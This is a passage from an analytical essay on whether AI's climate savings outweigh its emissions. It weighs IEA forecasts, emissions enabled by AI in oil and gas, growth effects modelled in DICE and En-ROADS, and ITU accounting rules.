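Some of the IEA's references are poor. Its source for the claim that AI tools can avoid up to half of the waste in construction materials is the website of a company that sells cost estimates. Its source for a 5% fuel saving across the Carnival cruise fleet is a site with no named authors. The global totals draw on case studies like these, so weak examples are a reason to doubt the totals.

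Google's Solar API uses AI to estimate how much power a roof could generate. Google estimated that the solar installations the tool supported in 2024 would avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions over their lifetimes, about 6,000 times what the tool's own computing emitted that year. As Joshi notes, the 6 million tonnes is the saving from the panels, many of which people would have installed anyway. Google's figure therefore overstates the tool's effect, but the tool would still avoid as much as its computing emitted if it was the deciding factor in one of every 6,000 installations, and it probably was in far more.

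Joshi concludes that companies can't use the savings from older AI to excuse the growth of generative AI, because society could have the savings without the growth. David Rolnick, a co-founder of Climate Change AI, makes the same argument. They are right about the boundary in consequential terms. If the decision is whether to build more data centres for chatbots, a steelworks' existing control software cuts emissions by the same amount either way, so its savings cancel out.

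Spencer and Singh accept most of the distinction. They say that specialised models use many orders of magnitude less energy than the largest general ones, and that many commercial energy tools still use older methods. They add that the two kinds of AI overlap. Methods developed for image generators now help robots recognise objects, and the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, has improved predictions of how new materials behave. Researchers and grid operators also increasingly use language models to search their own data.

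The IEA's figures show how large these spillovers would have to be. The agency projects that data-centre emissions will rise by about 170 million tonnes between 2024 and 2035. If generative AI caused all of that rise, it would have to produce about 12% of the full 1.4-billion-tonne saving to break even. If only a quarter of that saving were achieved, it would have to produce almost half of what remained.

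Joshi's sources can't show whether generative AI will reach either level, because they date from 2023 to 2025 and mostly describe older tools. For *AI greenwashing*, Desmarais (2026) asked OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and the IEA how they cite such estimates, but the article includes no replies. Companies could make generative AI's contribution easier to judge by naming the type of model behind each saving they publish.

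## AI in oil and gas: the emissions left out of the forecasts

The global forecasts by Google, the IEA, and Stern and colleagues all leave out enabled emissions from burning the extra oil and gas that AI helps companies produce. For example, Microsoft and ExxonMobil announced a partnership in 2019 that they said could raise ExxonMobil's output by as much as 50,000 barrels a day (Atkin, 2026, *AI’s climate problem is worse than we thought*).

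### How AI raises output

To find oil, companies send sound waves into the ground or seabed and use the echoes to build a three-dimensional picture of the rock. AI sharpens the picture and picks out formations that could hold oil. Processing one of these surveys used to take a year and can now take about two weeks, according to BCG figures in Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. *AI Was Supposed to Cut Emissions* (Hofmann, 2026) reports that Equinor, Norway's majority state-owned energy company, credits new seismic technology and AI with 27 discoveries on the Norwegian continental shelf. Equinor introduced the two together, so AI's separate contribution can't be determined from these discoveries.

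AI also helps engineers decide where to drill and steer the drill underground. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could cut the cost of drilling new wells in the United States by about 30%, according to IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids*. It could also raise the amount of recoverable oil there by 8% to 20%, or 10 to 30 billion barrels, because companies usually leave more than half of a field's oil underground when it costs too much to extract. The IEA's global estimates are smaller, at 5% more recoverable oil and gas and 10% lower costs for deepwater projects.

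Finally, AI reduces equipment downtime. TechRepublic's *Could AI Increase Fossil Fuel Emissions in APAC Oil and Gas?* (2026) describes how the Australian producer Woodside uses AI to decide how often to service machinery at a large gas project.

These gains affect the climate differently. A quicker repair puts more fuel on the market that week, while a new discovery may take years to produce anything. Some tools only bring production forward. If AI lets a company drain a field in 15 years instead of 20, yearly emissions rise at first and fall later, and the total stays the same. The total rises if AI makes it worthwhile to extract oil that the company would have left in the ground.

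Most published gains from AI in oil and gas are forecasts by companies, banks and consultancies. *Counting own goals* (Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra, 2026) found that this literature seldom explains how a tool produces its promised gain. It cites a 2024 review of 20 years of digital oilfield projects, which counted only cloud computing, regulatory control and wellhead sensors as mature. Companies were still scaling up deep learning, the method behind most modern AI.

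### The ExxonMobil barrels

Roussilhe and colleagues estimated the emissions that one project, the ExxonMobil partnership, could enable. Microsoft supplied sensors, cloud computing and dashboards to XTO Energy, an ExxonMobil subsidiary that extracts shale oil in the Permian Basin of the southern United States. XTO had planned to produce a million barrels a day there in 2024, so 50,000 more barrels a day would be a 5% increase.

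They assumed that the project would reach the full 50,000 barrels in 2025 and that the wells would be out of action 15% of the time. They then multiplied the output by the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure for the emissions from an average barrel:

$$50{,}000 \times 365 \times 0.85 \times 431.87\ \text{kg} \approx 6.7\ \text{million tonnes}$$

If output grew steadily from 2019, the total by the end of 2025 would be 23.4 million tonnes. The 6.7 million tonnes for 2025 equals 43% of the total emissions Microsoft reported for 2024 under the market-based method, or 27% under the location-based method.

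The 50,000 barrels are a target the companies announced, not a measurement. The project also involves sensors and data storage as much as AI. Roussilhe and colleagues call their estimate conservative because extracting shale oil takes more energy than extracting conventional oil. But they count every barrel as an addition to world consumption, which could make the estimate several times too high.

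Their other example, software for oil refineries, is less convincing because it starts from money saved rather than barrels. They divided the 2024 emissions of Valero, a large American refiner, by its profit, which gives about 11.7 tonnes for each $1,000 of profit. They then multiplied this by the $5 million to $50 million that the software might save Valero each year, to get 58,000 to 583,000 tonnes. This assumes that a dollar saved leads to as much extra refining as an average dollar of profit, although the company might pay the dollar to shareholders. The estimate would also have doubled if Valero had made half the profit with the same emissions.

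### Why an extra barrel is not a full barrel burned

When XTO sells another barrel of oil, world consumption may rise by less than a barrel. The extra supply lowers the price slightly, so buyers use a little more oil, and other producers pump a little less because their most expensive wells are no longer profitable. Part of XTO's barrel therefore replaces other producers' oil, which is a displaced activity like the bus trip that a robotaxi replaces.

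The split depends on two elasticities. The size of the demand elasticity, *ed*, is the percentage by which consumption rises when the price falls by 1%. The supply elasticity, *es*, is the percentage by which producers cut output for the same fall in price. Suppose AI lets producers offer an additional amount *S* at the old price, measured as a percentage of the market. If the price then falls by *x* per cent, buyers take *ed* × *x* more and producers withdraw *es* × *x*. The price stops falling when the two together have absorbed the surplus:

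$$S = (e_d + e_s)\,x$$

Consumption has then risen by

$$e_d\,x = S \times \frac{e_d}{e_d + e_s}$$

The elasticities in the table are illustrative, chosen to show how much the answer moves.

| Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Share of the extra oil that adds to consumption | Added emissions from the ExxonMobil project in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 25% | 1.7 million tonnes |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 3.3 million tonnes |
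| 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% | 5.0 million tonnes |
| Any | 0 | 100% | 6.7 million tonnes |

The last row is the estimate by Roussilhe and colleagues, which is right only if no other producer cuts output in response. If Saudi Arabia and its partners instead cut production by 42,500 barrels a day to defend the price, consumption wouldn't rise at all.

The table can't be checked against oil market data because the project's effect is too small to see there. The world uses roughly 100 million barrels a day, so the project adds about 0.04% to supply. With both elasticities at 0.3, the price falls by about 0.07%, or five cents on a $70 barrel, which is less than it moves on most days. Even if the project's effect on XTO's output could be measured perfectly, estimating its effect on consumption would still require a model.

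The displaced barrels may also be dirtier or cleaner than the new ones. If half of XTO's extra oil displaces heavier crude that emits 500 kilograms a barrel, the project adds 2.8 million tonnes instead of 3.3 million. Cheaper natural gas lowers emissions where it replaces coal, because a gas plant emits about half as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as a coal plant, but it raises them where it replaces wind or solar power.

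The formula estimates the effect of ExxonMobil getting the software, but it doesn't settle whether Microsoft should sell it, because a competitor might supply something similar. Roberts (2026) put this objection to Holly Alpine and the economist Maksym Chepeliev in *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*, an interview published in December. If rivals would have delivered 80% of the same gain, and half of each extra barrel adds to consumption, Microsoft's decision adds about 0.67 million tonnes a year, a tenth of the original figure. The objection is weaker if several suppliers withdraw together or if the tools are hard to copy. Alpine, a former senior manager at Microsoft, told Atkin that technology companies have teams of engineers and salespeople who work only for the fossil fuel industry.

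### A model of the whole economy

In August 2026, Holly Alpine, Chepeliev, Will Alpine and Nathan Geldner published the first detailed attempt to estimate enabled emissions worldwide. Their paper, *AI's fossil fuel applications enable more emissions than its renewables applications avoid* (*npj Climate Action*), uses a computer model of the global economy in which prices, demand and investment in each industry respond to changes in the others. So the model already allows for displaced barrels, and applying the elasticity formula to its results would count them twice.

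The researchers collected data and forecasts on how much AI helps fossil fuel and renewable energy companies, Inside Climate News reports. They converted these into productivity changes, meaning how much more an industry can produce from the same labour, equipment and materials. They considered levels of AI use from none to heavy, and adjusted the results to fit the IEA's projections for 2035. They ran 64 scenarios, varying the gains in fossil fuels, renewables and other parts of the energy system.

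A separate model in *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) shows how a productivity gain can raise emissions. When fossil fuel producers become 1% more productive, the price of fossil energy falls by about 0.9%, spending on exploration rises by 0.18% and extraction by 0.03%. People and firms use more fossil energy, so emissions rise. Renewable energy use also rises slightly because cheaper fuel makes the whole economy grow, but not enough to prevent the increase in emissions.

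Alpine and colleagues found that if AI spreads at roughly the same pace in fossil fuels and renewables, it adds a net 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.2% to 4.8% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024. The gains in fossil fuels alone would add 0.6 to 2.4 billion tonnes, according to *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions*, a Ukrainian news site's summary of the paper. The difference between the two ranges is the emissions that the gains in renewables would avoid.

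| Change in yearly emissions (billion tonnes) | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| AI in fossil fuels | +0.60 | +2.40 |
| AI in renewables | −0.13 | −0.60 |
| Net | +0.47 | +1.80 |

If AI produced equal gains in renewables and fossil fuels, the renewable gains would cancel between a fifth and a quarter of the emissions from the fossil fuel gains. Alpine and colleagues report that renewables would need gains four to five times larger to break even.

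Holly Alpine told Axios that emissions fell only in the scenarios where AI gave fossil fuels no productivity gain (*AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions*, 2026). That result depends partly on which scenarios the researchers chose. Given the break-even, emissions should also have fallen in a scenario where oil companies gained 2% and wind and solar companies gained 15%. The result therefore implies that none of the 64 scenarios gave renewables so large a lead.

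The study's most quoted figure is that enabled emissions are 3.3 to 13.3 times those of data centres. Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables*, a press release from an American advocacy group, specifies that this multiple covers only the fossil fuel gains. It comes from dividing 0.6 and 2.4 billion tonnes by the 180 million tonnes that the IEA attributes to data centres. Inside Climate News applied the 13-fold figure to the net increase, for which the correct range is 2.6 to 10 times. Both ranges compare results from a model fitted to 2035 with data centre emissions today. Against the 350 million tonnes that the IEA forecasts for data centres in 2035, the net increase is 1.3 to 5.1 times as large.

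### Are the assumed gains plausible?

By a rough calculation, productivity gains of about 6% to 24% could add 0.6 to 2.4 billion tonnes of emissions a year. If a 1% gain lowers the price of fossil energy by 0.9%, and the demand elasticity is 0.3, people burn 0.27% more. Energy-related emissions are about 38 billion tonnes a year, so each 1% gain adds about 0.1 billion tonnes.

Industry forecasts are similar in size. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* cites an analysis in which AI and other digital tools cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10% to 20%. But the price of petrol also covers refining, transport and tax, so a 10% saving at the well lowers it by much less than 10%. Measured savings also tend to be smaller than forecast, as the thermostat programmes showed. If AI delivered only a quarter of the assumed gains in both industries, the net increase in emissions would be roughly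 0.1 to 0.45 billion tonnes.

The largest industry forecast can't be right as a forecast of added emissions. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that AI could help companies extract 470 billion to 1 trillion more barrels from existing fields by 2050. Roussilhe and colleagues converted this to 18 to 38 billion barrels a year, which would emit 7.8 to 16.6 billion tonnes. They call these estimates unrealistic or even absurd. The world burns around 37 billion barrels a year, so at the high end, either the world would have to double its consumption or other producers would have to shut down almost completely. Most of that oil, if companies ever extracted it, would displace other oil.

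### Why fossil fuels gain more

Fossil fuels supply over 80% of the world's primary energy, so a 1% improvement affects a much larger industry than the same improvement in renewables. Oil companies can also use AI to raise output quickly from existing fields, while a wind developer needs new turbines, grid connections and storage to make much difference. This advantage will shrink as renewables grow. Brian Janous, a former Microsoft colleague of Holly Alpine who now runs a data-centre developer, told Axios that clean technology will win anyway and that it would be better to focus on how AI can help it.

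Alpine and colleagues treat equal adoption as the neutral case. If oil companies buy more digital technology than clean energy companies do, that assumption makes AI's effect on emissions look better than it is. Roussilhe and colleagues compared these purchases using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. They found that in 2022, about four dollars of digital products and services went to oil and gas for every dollar that went to renewable and nuclear energy. The yearly flow to oil and gas grew from $20 billion in 2000 to $48 billion in 2022, although it averaged only 2% of the digital sector's sales.

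The four-to-one ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. The digital sector in these tables includes telephone services, printing, photocopiers and cash registers, and the data end before the boom in generative AI. Oil and gas also supply roughly three times as much energy as renewables and nuclear, so the gap in digital spending per unit of energy is modest. Roussilhe and colleagues reply, in effect, that the ratio should favour clean energy by now, because the world invested $2.2 trillion in clean energy in 2025 and $1.1 trillion in fossil fuels, and wind and solar farms depend heavily on digital controls. They add that buying digital tools doesn't prove that the tools raised production.

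When the oil price collapsed in 2014, spending on digital technology didn't collapse with it, and some producers bought more in the hope of cutting costs. Lower costs could keep oil on the market that would otherwise have been unprofitable at the lower price. One of the two experts whom Schön and colleagues interviewed about fossil fuels made a similar point about AI, arguing that companies use it to keep earning from fossil fuels for as long as they can.

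### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include breakthroughs in clean technology, such as fusion or batteries that can store electricity for weeks. Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised Alpine and colleagues, told Axios that there was "a lot of AI dreaming out there" and no obvious way to model it. That is a fair reason to leave breakthroughs out, but it means the result isn't a forecast of AI's whole effect. To cancel the net increase, breakthroughs would have to replace 1,200 to 4,500 terawatt-hours of gas power a year, or about half as much coal power. That would be a lot to replace by 2035, but it may be possible over several decades.

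The study also leaves out emissions from data centres and from making computer hardware, which would add to the total. Including methane could raise or lower the total, because more drilling means more leaks but AI can help operators find them. TechRepublic reports IEA estimates that fossil fuel operations in South and Southeast Asia emitted about 13 million tonnes of methane in 2025, that existing technology could cut this by more than half, and that 60% of the cut would cost producers nothing. That 60% is about 4 million tonnes of methane, which over a century causes as much warming as roughly 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If AI got operators to make those repairs, it would cancel almost a quarter of the low-end increase. But producers already neglect repairs that cost them nothing, so a lack of information may not be the main obstacle.

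Policy affects the result more than any of this. According to the paper's summary, AI still added about 0.7 billion tonnes a year with a carbon price of $80 a tonne, but only 0.1 billion with a price of $308. A binding cap on emissions would eliminate the effect, because cheaper fuel would raise the price of permits rather than the amount burned.

Two of the four authors have a stake in the result. Will and Holly Alpine left Microsoft in 2024 and founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign, which wants technology companies held accountable for their work with oil producers. The paper was peer reviewed, and Chepeliev, a Purdue University economist, works on the underlying model. But campaigners helped choose the scenarios, just as Google's staff chose the boundary for Google's avoided emissions, so it would be useful for other economists to run the model with their own scenarios.

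The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, disputes the idea that more energy means more emissions. Its spokesperson, Andrea Woods, told Axios that the American industry keeps producing more energy "while reducing emissions" through better technology and practices. Woods didn't specify which emissions. Suppose a company emits 50 kilograms in extracting each barrel and its customers emit 430 in burning it. If AI cuts extraction emissions to 40 kilograms per barrel and raises output from 100 barrels to 105, the company's own emissions fall by 16%, but total emissions, including those from burning the oil, rise by almost 3%. The reply and the study can both be accurate because their boundaries differ.

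### The effect on the forecast savings

Adding enabled emissions to the IEA's calculation greatly raises the share of AI's potential 1.4-billion-tonne saving needed to break even. A quarter of that saving would offset emissions from data centres alone. With the low estimate of enabled emissions, 0.47 billion tonnes, AI would have to deliver about 59% of the saving, before any rebound. With the high estimate, 1.8 billion tonnes, even the full saving wouldn't be enough. These are net estimates, the right ones to use here because they already account for AI's help to wind and solar power, which the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes leaves out.

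This calculation assumes that oil companies adopt AI whether or not steelworks and building managers do. Chevron, ExxonMobil, Aramco and the United Arab Emirates' ADNOC already say that AI is helping them choose where to drill or get more out of existing fields. The IEA, however, sees no momentum towards the widespread adoption that its projected savings depend on. If AI spread slowly everywhere, both the savings and the enabled emissions would be smaller, and the 59% would be too high.

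## Faster economic growth: the largest effect and the hardest to assign

Cheaper oil extraction is one example of a wider effect. When AI makes any industry more productive, the economy can supply more goods and services, and supplying them usually takes more energy. Climate researchers describe the link with the Kaya identity, which splits emissions into four factors:

$$\text{emissions} = \text{population} \times \frac{\text{output}}{\text{person}} \times \frac{\text{energy}}{\text{output}} \times \frac{\text{emissions}}{\text{energy}}$$

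If AI raises output per person by 25% and changes nothing else, emissions also rise by 25%. Emissions per unit of output (the last two factors multiplied together) would have to fall by 20% to keep total emissions level, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Route planners and building controls lower the energy used per unit of output. The IEA and Stern and colleagues count savings like these in their forecasts but leave out the extra emissions from a larger economy.

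### Why most assessments leave growth out

Different researchers study AI's effect on economic output and its effect on emissions. Wilson, Krey and colleagues note in *Digitalisation impacts on energy transitions and climate targets* that several economic studies have projected AI's effect on output without estimating the resulting emissions. Detailed energy models can trace how a digital tool changes car traffic or heating, but researchers have not yet linked them to models of the whole economy.

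Estimates of the size of the effect also vary widely. En-ROADS, a climate simulator developed by Climate Interactive and MIT's Sloan School of Management, now lets users add an AI boost to world output, according to Climate Interactive's *New in En‑ROADS* (2026). Climate Interactive lists some of the estimates. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add $7 trillion to world output over ten years, McKinsey expects $17.1 to $26.6 trillion a year, and an MIT study puts the gain in American output at only 0.7% in ten years. Because the estimates vary so much, the boost is set to zero by default. That is reasonable for a slider, but all of these estimates are above zero, so a user who leaves it alone will probably see too little warming from AI.

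The lowest estimates of the emissions come from studies that assume small gains. *Watts and Bots* (Harding and Moreno-Cruz, 2024), which Google funded, calculated the effect for the United States. It used expert ratings of how much AI could help with 19,265 work tasks, and assumed that firms would find AI worthwhile for 23% of the suitable tasks and save 27% of the labour cost on those. Under these assumptions, output rises by at most 0.23% in any industry. Multiplying each industry's extra output by its energy use and emissions per dollar gives about 0.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.02% of American emissions.

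Even if AI did every suitable task for free, the same method would give only about 14 million tonnes, or 0.3%. The method covers the one-off gain from AI doing existing tasks more cheaply. If AI also speeds up invention, the gain keeps growing.

The IEA estimates that growth caused by AI could raise the world's energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%, depending on how widely people adopt it. Demand would rise by less than output because most of the extra output would come from services in rich countries, where growth needs less additional energy. If companies widely adopted the AI tools in the IEA's savings forecast, those tools would cut final energy use by about 3% in the same year. By these estimates, growth could cancel from about a third of the saving to more than all of it.

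### Adding AI to a climate-economy model

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) combines growth with AI's other effects in DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. In DICE, output causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming destroys part of the output. An imaginary planner divides what remains in each five-year period among consumption, investment and cutting emissions to make people as well off as possible over the long run.

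Ye and colleagues added an AI sector with its own capital and workers. The more it produces, the faster productivity grows and the more tasks machines take over. In simplified form, emissions before any climate policy are

$$E = (1-s)\,(c\,K + c_{AI}\,K_{AI})$$

Here *K* is ordinary capital, such as factories and vehicles, and *K*<sub>AI</sub> is the AI sector's capital. They emit *c* and *c*<sub>AI</sub> per dollar, and the AI rate is higher because data centres use so much energy. Growth increases *K*. AI tools avoid a share *s* of emissions, set so that they save 3 billion tonnes in 2035, which is between the IEA's forecast and that of Stern and colleagues.

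AI also reduces the damage that warming does, for example through better flood warnings. Ye and colleagues estimate that 3°C of warming would reduce output by 3.12% without AI's help and by 1.81% if AI reaches its full potential, and they assume it reaches half of that potential by 2050. They acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports estimates of this benefit.

They modelled two growth paths. On the first, AI affects growth about as much as computers and the internet did, and output per person grows by about 2.1% a year from mid-century, whereas growth in standard DICE slows to 1.8% by 2100. On the second, AI starts a new industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1% a year by 2100. The results below assume weak climate policy, with an average carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises 2.5% a year.

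| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO2) | Computer-like path | Industrial-revolution path |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DICE | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Larger economy | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| AI's own computing | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Savings from AI tools (the remainder) | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Total | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming added by 2100 | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

On both paths, economic growth alone adds more emissions than AI tools save. On the industrial-revolution path, however, computing is the largest source of added emissions, at 40.4 billion tonnes, which is more than all of the world's energy-related emissions today.

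The computing figures are probably too high. Ye and colleagues derived the AI sector's emissions per dollar by dividing 220 million tonnes, an estimate based on studies of data centres in general, by $0.95 trillion of AI capital in 2020. But AI-focused data centres used only about a third of all data centres' electricity in 2025, according to Climate Interactive. If AI's computing emitted a third as much as the table shows, it would add 3.3 billion tonnes on the first path and 13.5 billion on the second, less than growth adds on either. AI would still raise emissions in 2100, by roughly 8 billion tonnes on the first path and 22 billion on the second.

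Standard DICE already includes some AI. To reproduce it, Ye and colleagues held AI investment at its 2020 share of output, 0.31%. The growth forecasts in DICE also draw on surveys of economists, including some who specialise in AI. The table therefore leaves out whatever growth from AI those economists already expected, and the emissions from that growth.

Stopping the count in 2100 leaves out much of the warming, because carbon dioxide emitted late in the century keeps accumulating. In standard DICE with weak policy, warming eventually peaks at 5.4°C. On the computer-like path it peaks at 6.4°C, which is about 1°C higher and ten times the added warming in 2100. On the other path it peaks at 6.9°C. These later figures are less reliable because they assume that governments keep climate policy weak for generations as the damage grows.

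AI tools would have to cut the whole economy's carbon intensity by about 28% on the first path and 90% on the second for AI to stop adding emissions. The first cut is similar to the difference in carbon intensity between Cambodia and Greece, and the second to the difference between Pakistan and Sweden. Emissions in 2100 alone imply cuts of about 27% and 50%, so the 90% must come from a stricter test, perhaps one that also covers other years.

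The strongest objection to the industrial-revolution path is that its assumptions about growth and clean technology are inconsistent. AI more than doubles the growth rate, partly by speeding up invention, yet clean technology improves little faster than it would without AI. In the model, carbon intensity falls at a preset rate, apart from the savings from AI tools. An AI that transformed every other industry would probably also make batteries, reactors and solar panels cheaper, and richer countries could afford more of them.

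### Emissions now, savings later

In *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Sterman and Turliuk (2026) doubt that inventions would arrive soon enough. They built their framework into En-ROADS, which lets users see how different assumptions about energy, policy and growth affect temperature.

If AI eventually raises world output by 25%, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C, according to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026). AI's own emissions add perhaps 0.1°C, and making AI four times as energy-efficient hardly changes the result, partly because cheaper computing leads to more use.

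Even 0.1°C looks high for the warming from data centres. In the simulator's baseline, they emit about 0.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026 and 1.25 billion in 2100, which adds up to about 60 billion tonnes if emissions rise steadily. Climate scientists estimate that each trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so 60 billion would add roughly 0.03°C, a tenth of the warming from growth.

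The 0.3°C result for growth is larger than the 0.1°C on Ye's computer-like path mostly because the assumed boost is larger. Growing at 2.1% a year instead of 1.8% for fifty years makes people about 16% richer, and most of that gain comes late in the century. En-ROADS users must choose both the size of the boost and how soon it arrives, so the 0.3°C is an estimate of what a 25% boost would do and isn't evidence that one will happen.

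Sterman and Turliuk's main point about timing is that AI raises emissions today, while the inventions it might produce have to go through laboratories, pilot projects and financing before anyone can build them on a large scale. They call the emissions in the meantime a carbon debt. They write that "carbon neutrality does not imply climate neutrality", because some of the damage will last for decades to millennia even if later savings repay the debt.

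Suppose AI adds one billion tonnes of CO2 a year for 20 years and then avoids one billion tonnes a year for the next 20. An assessment of all 40 years would show no net change in emissions. But the 20 billion extra tonnes emitted by year 20 would warm the planet by about 0.009°C, and it would be slightly warmer throughout the 40 years than it would have been without AI. The later reductions would not bring back the ice that melted or the forests that burned because of this warming.

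*Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget* (2026) makes the same argument about the cumulative emissions still allowed under the world's climate targets. Carbon Pulse's *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (2026) describes a study, apparently the same one, in which fast deployment adds almost 3 billion tonnes before savings overtake AI's own emissions. That would warm the planet by about a thousandth of a degree. The effect of data centres alone is therefore small, and the timing argument matters mainly if faster growth adds emissions for decades.

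Inventions also don't always displace fossil fuels. *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, by Walsh, reports that Sterman tested a scenario in which ideas from AI halve the cost of new nuclear plants. The plants replaced many coal and gas plants, but they also replaced wind and solar farms that companies would otherwise have built, and the climate benefit was negligible. Climate Interactive is more optimistic than Sterman and expects the benefits of AI-driven climate solutions to outweigh the debt eventually, though the simulator doesn't model those solutions directly and users have to add them by moving other sliders.

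### Should the ledger include growth?

By the consequential test, an assessment of AI's impact should count the emissions from any economic growth AI causes. If output would have been lower without AI, emissions would have been lower too, and an assessment that leaves out the difference uses the wrong counterfactual.

A rule that attributes the emissions from economic growth to AI also applies to everything else that makes people richer. A good school raises its pupils' earnings, and they spend some of the money on flights and bigger homes. Few people would call the school a climate problem, because accounting that includes the flights also includes the earnings. An assessor who attributes the emissions from growth to AI has to attribute the income to it too, and a company that advertises AI's contribution to national income can't leave out the emissions that come with it.

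Ye and colleagues make this comparison by converting gains and losses into permanent changes in consumption. A gain of 7.62% leaves people as well off as if they could consume 7.62% more every year. The gains in the table include growth and the reduced damage from warming, and the net figures are those gains minus the climate losses.

| Change in permanent consumption | Computer-like path | Industrial-revolution path |
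|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI | +7.62% | +87.18% |
| Climate loss, weak policy | −1.59% | −23.24% |
| Net gain, weak policy | +6.03% | +63.94% |
| Climate loss, optimal carbon tax | −0.28% | −0.99% |
| Net gain, optimal carbon tax | +7.34% | +86.19% |

With weak policy, climate losses cancel about a fifth of the gain on the first path and a quarter on the second. With an optimal carbon tax, they cancel 3.64% and 1.14% of the gain. So attributing the growth to AI makes its carbon account much worse, but its effect on overall welfare stays clearly positive.

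That conclusion depends on how much damage warming does. Ye and colleagues repeated the calculation with two other damage estimates from a review of published studies. On the computer-like path, climate losses cancel only 5% of the gain under the lower estimate but 106% under the higher one, so AI leaves people slightly worse off in the higher-damage run. Of the twelve weak-policy runs that include AI's help with adapting to warming, only that one has no net gain. Without that help, the same run has a climate loss of 26.35% against an economic gain of 6.87%.

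The totals also add up gains and losses across the whole world. Ye and colleagues left out how income is shared, although in their model AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital. A net gain of 6% could therefore include large losses for a farmer whose crops fail and who owns no shares. The gain may be large enough in money terms to compensate the farmer, but the model doesn't require anyone to do so.

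### Who is responsible for the extra warming

Governments could prevent most of the loss, which makes it harder to say who caused it. An optimal carbon tax removes 82% of the climate loss on the computer-like path and 96% on the other. The weak policy in the model amounts to a carbon price of about $13 a tonne in 2050, compared with an optimal tax of $105 on both paths.

| Warming by 2100 | Standard DICE | Computer-like path | Industrial-revolution path |
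|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Optimal carbon tax | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 3.3°C |
| Policy that limits warming to 2°C | 2.0°C | 2.0°C | 2.0°C |

The optimal tax lowers warming by 0.7°C to 0.9°C, depending on the path. On the computer-like path, that reduction is several times the warming AI adds. The IEA similarly concludes that energy policy and technology affect energy demand much more than growth caused by AI could.

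Some of the loss in the welfare calculation may not be due to AI. Ye and colleagues calculated the loss by comparing each scenario with a hypothetical one in which AI raises incomes but temperatures follow a path from standard DICE. They measured AI's gains against standard DICE with an optimal tax. If the temperatures also came from that version, the loss under weak policy includes warming that weak policy would have caused without AI, and a fifth is too large a share to attribute to AI.

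The rest of the damage can't be divided neatly between the extra growth and the weak policy, because it needs both. How much to assign to AI depends on whose decision the assessment is meant to inform. An AI company should assume the climate policy it expects, which today means a weak one, so it can't excuse its emissions by assuming a carbon tax that doesn't exist. A company that lobbies against a carbon price is less justified in treating policy as someone else's decision. A government choosing a carbon price should take AI's growth as given and count the damage the price would prevent as a benefit of the price. Adding the two results together would count the same damage twice.

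Cutting emissions under the optimal tax also costs money. Ye and colleagues describe the 3.64% and 1.14% as covering only climate damage, so those figures may leave out that cost. Their figures for a 2°C limit include it, and the loss cancels 10.60% and 2.98% of the gain. By 2100, on the industrial-revolution path with an optimal tax, the world would spend about $95 trillion a year on cutting emissions, equal to 70% of its 2020 output, though it would be far richer by then.

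Despite that cost, strong climate policy makes AI a better investment in the model, because less warming leaves a larger economy for AI to improve. On the industrial-revolution path, the best share of output to invest in AI in 2100 is 5.1% with weak policy and 12.7% with a 2°C limit. Sterman and Turliuk also recommend a carbon price and rules that make companies disclose AI's environmental impacts. With a carbon price, nobody has to work out which emissions AI caused, because the data-centre operator pays for the emissions from its electricity and a family that spends its AI-boosted income on a flight pays for the emissions from the fuel.

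## What accounting standards already require

Few governments charge the carbon prices that these models recommend, so someone still has to work out which emissions an AI system causes or prevents. Standards bodies, business groups and governments have written rules for this. Most are voluntary, and the rules differ on which emissions to count.

### Savings in other sectors

Recommendation L.1480, *Enabling the Net Zero transition*, has the most detailed rules for assessing how digital services change emissions elsewhere in the economy. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, published the current edition in July 2025, replacing one from 2022.

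The ITU sorts effects into three orders. First-order effects are the tool's own footprint. Second-order effects are changes in emissions that come from using it, such as the fuel a routing app saves. Higher-order effects are the changes in consumption and lifestyle that follow, including rebound. Many other writers call those behavioural changes "second-order", so a company can truthfully report that it covered second-order effects even if it left out rebound.

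Assessors have to define a reference scenario, ITU's term for the counterfactual. They also draw a "consequence tree", a diagram that starts with someone using the tool and branches into everything that changes as a result. The assessor chooses one of three tiers, which determines how much of the tree the final figure includes. *GHG impact assessment of vertical/cross-domains use cases* (2025), a report by the industry association AIOTI, reproduces the clauses, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

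| Tier | Saving, net of the tool's footprint | Higher-order effects, including rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shall assess | Shall assess, in numbers if the estimate is robust and otherwise in words |
| 2 | Shall assess | Shall identify |
| 3 | Shall consider | Should identify |

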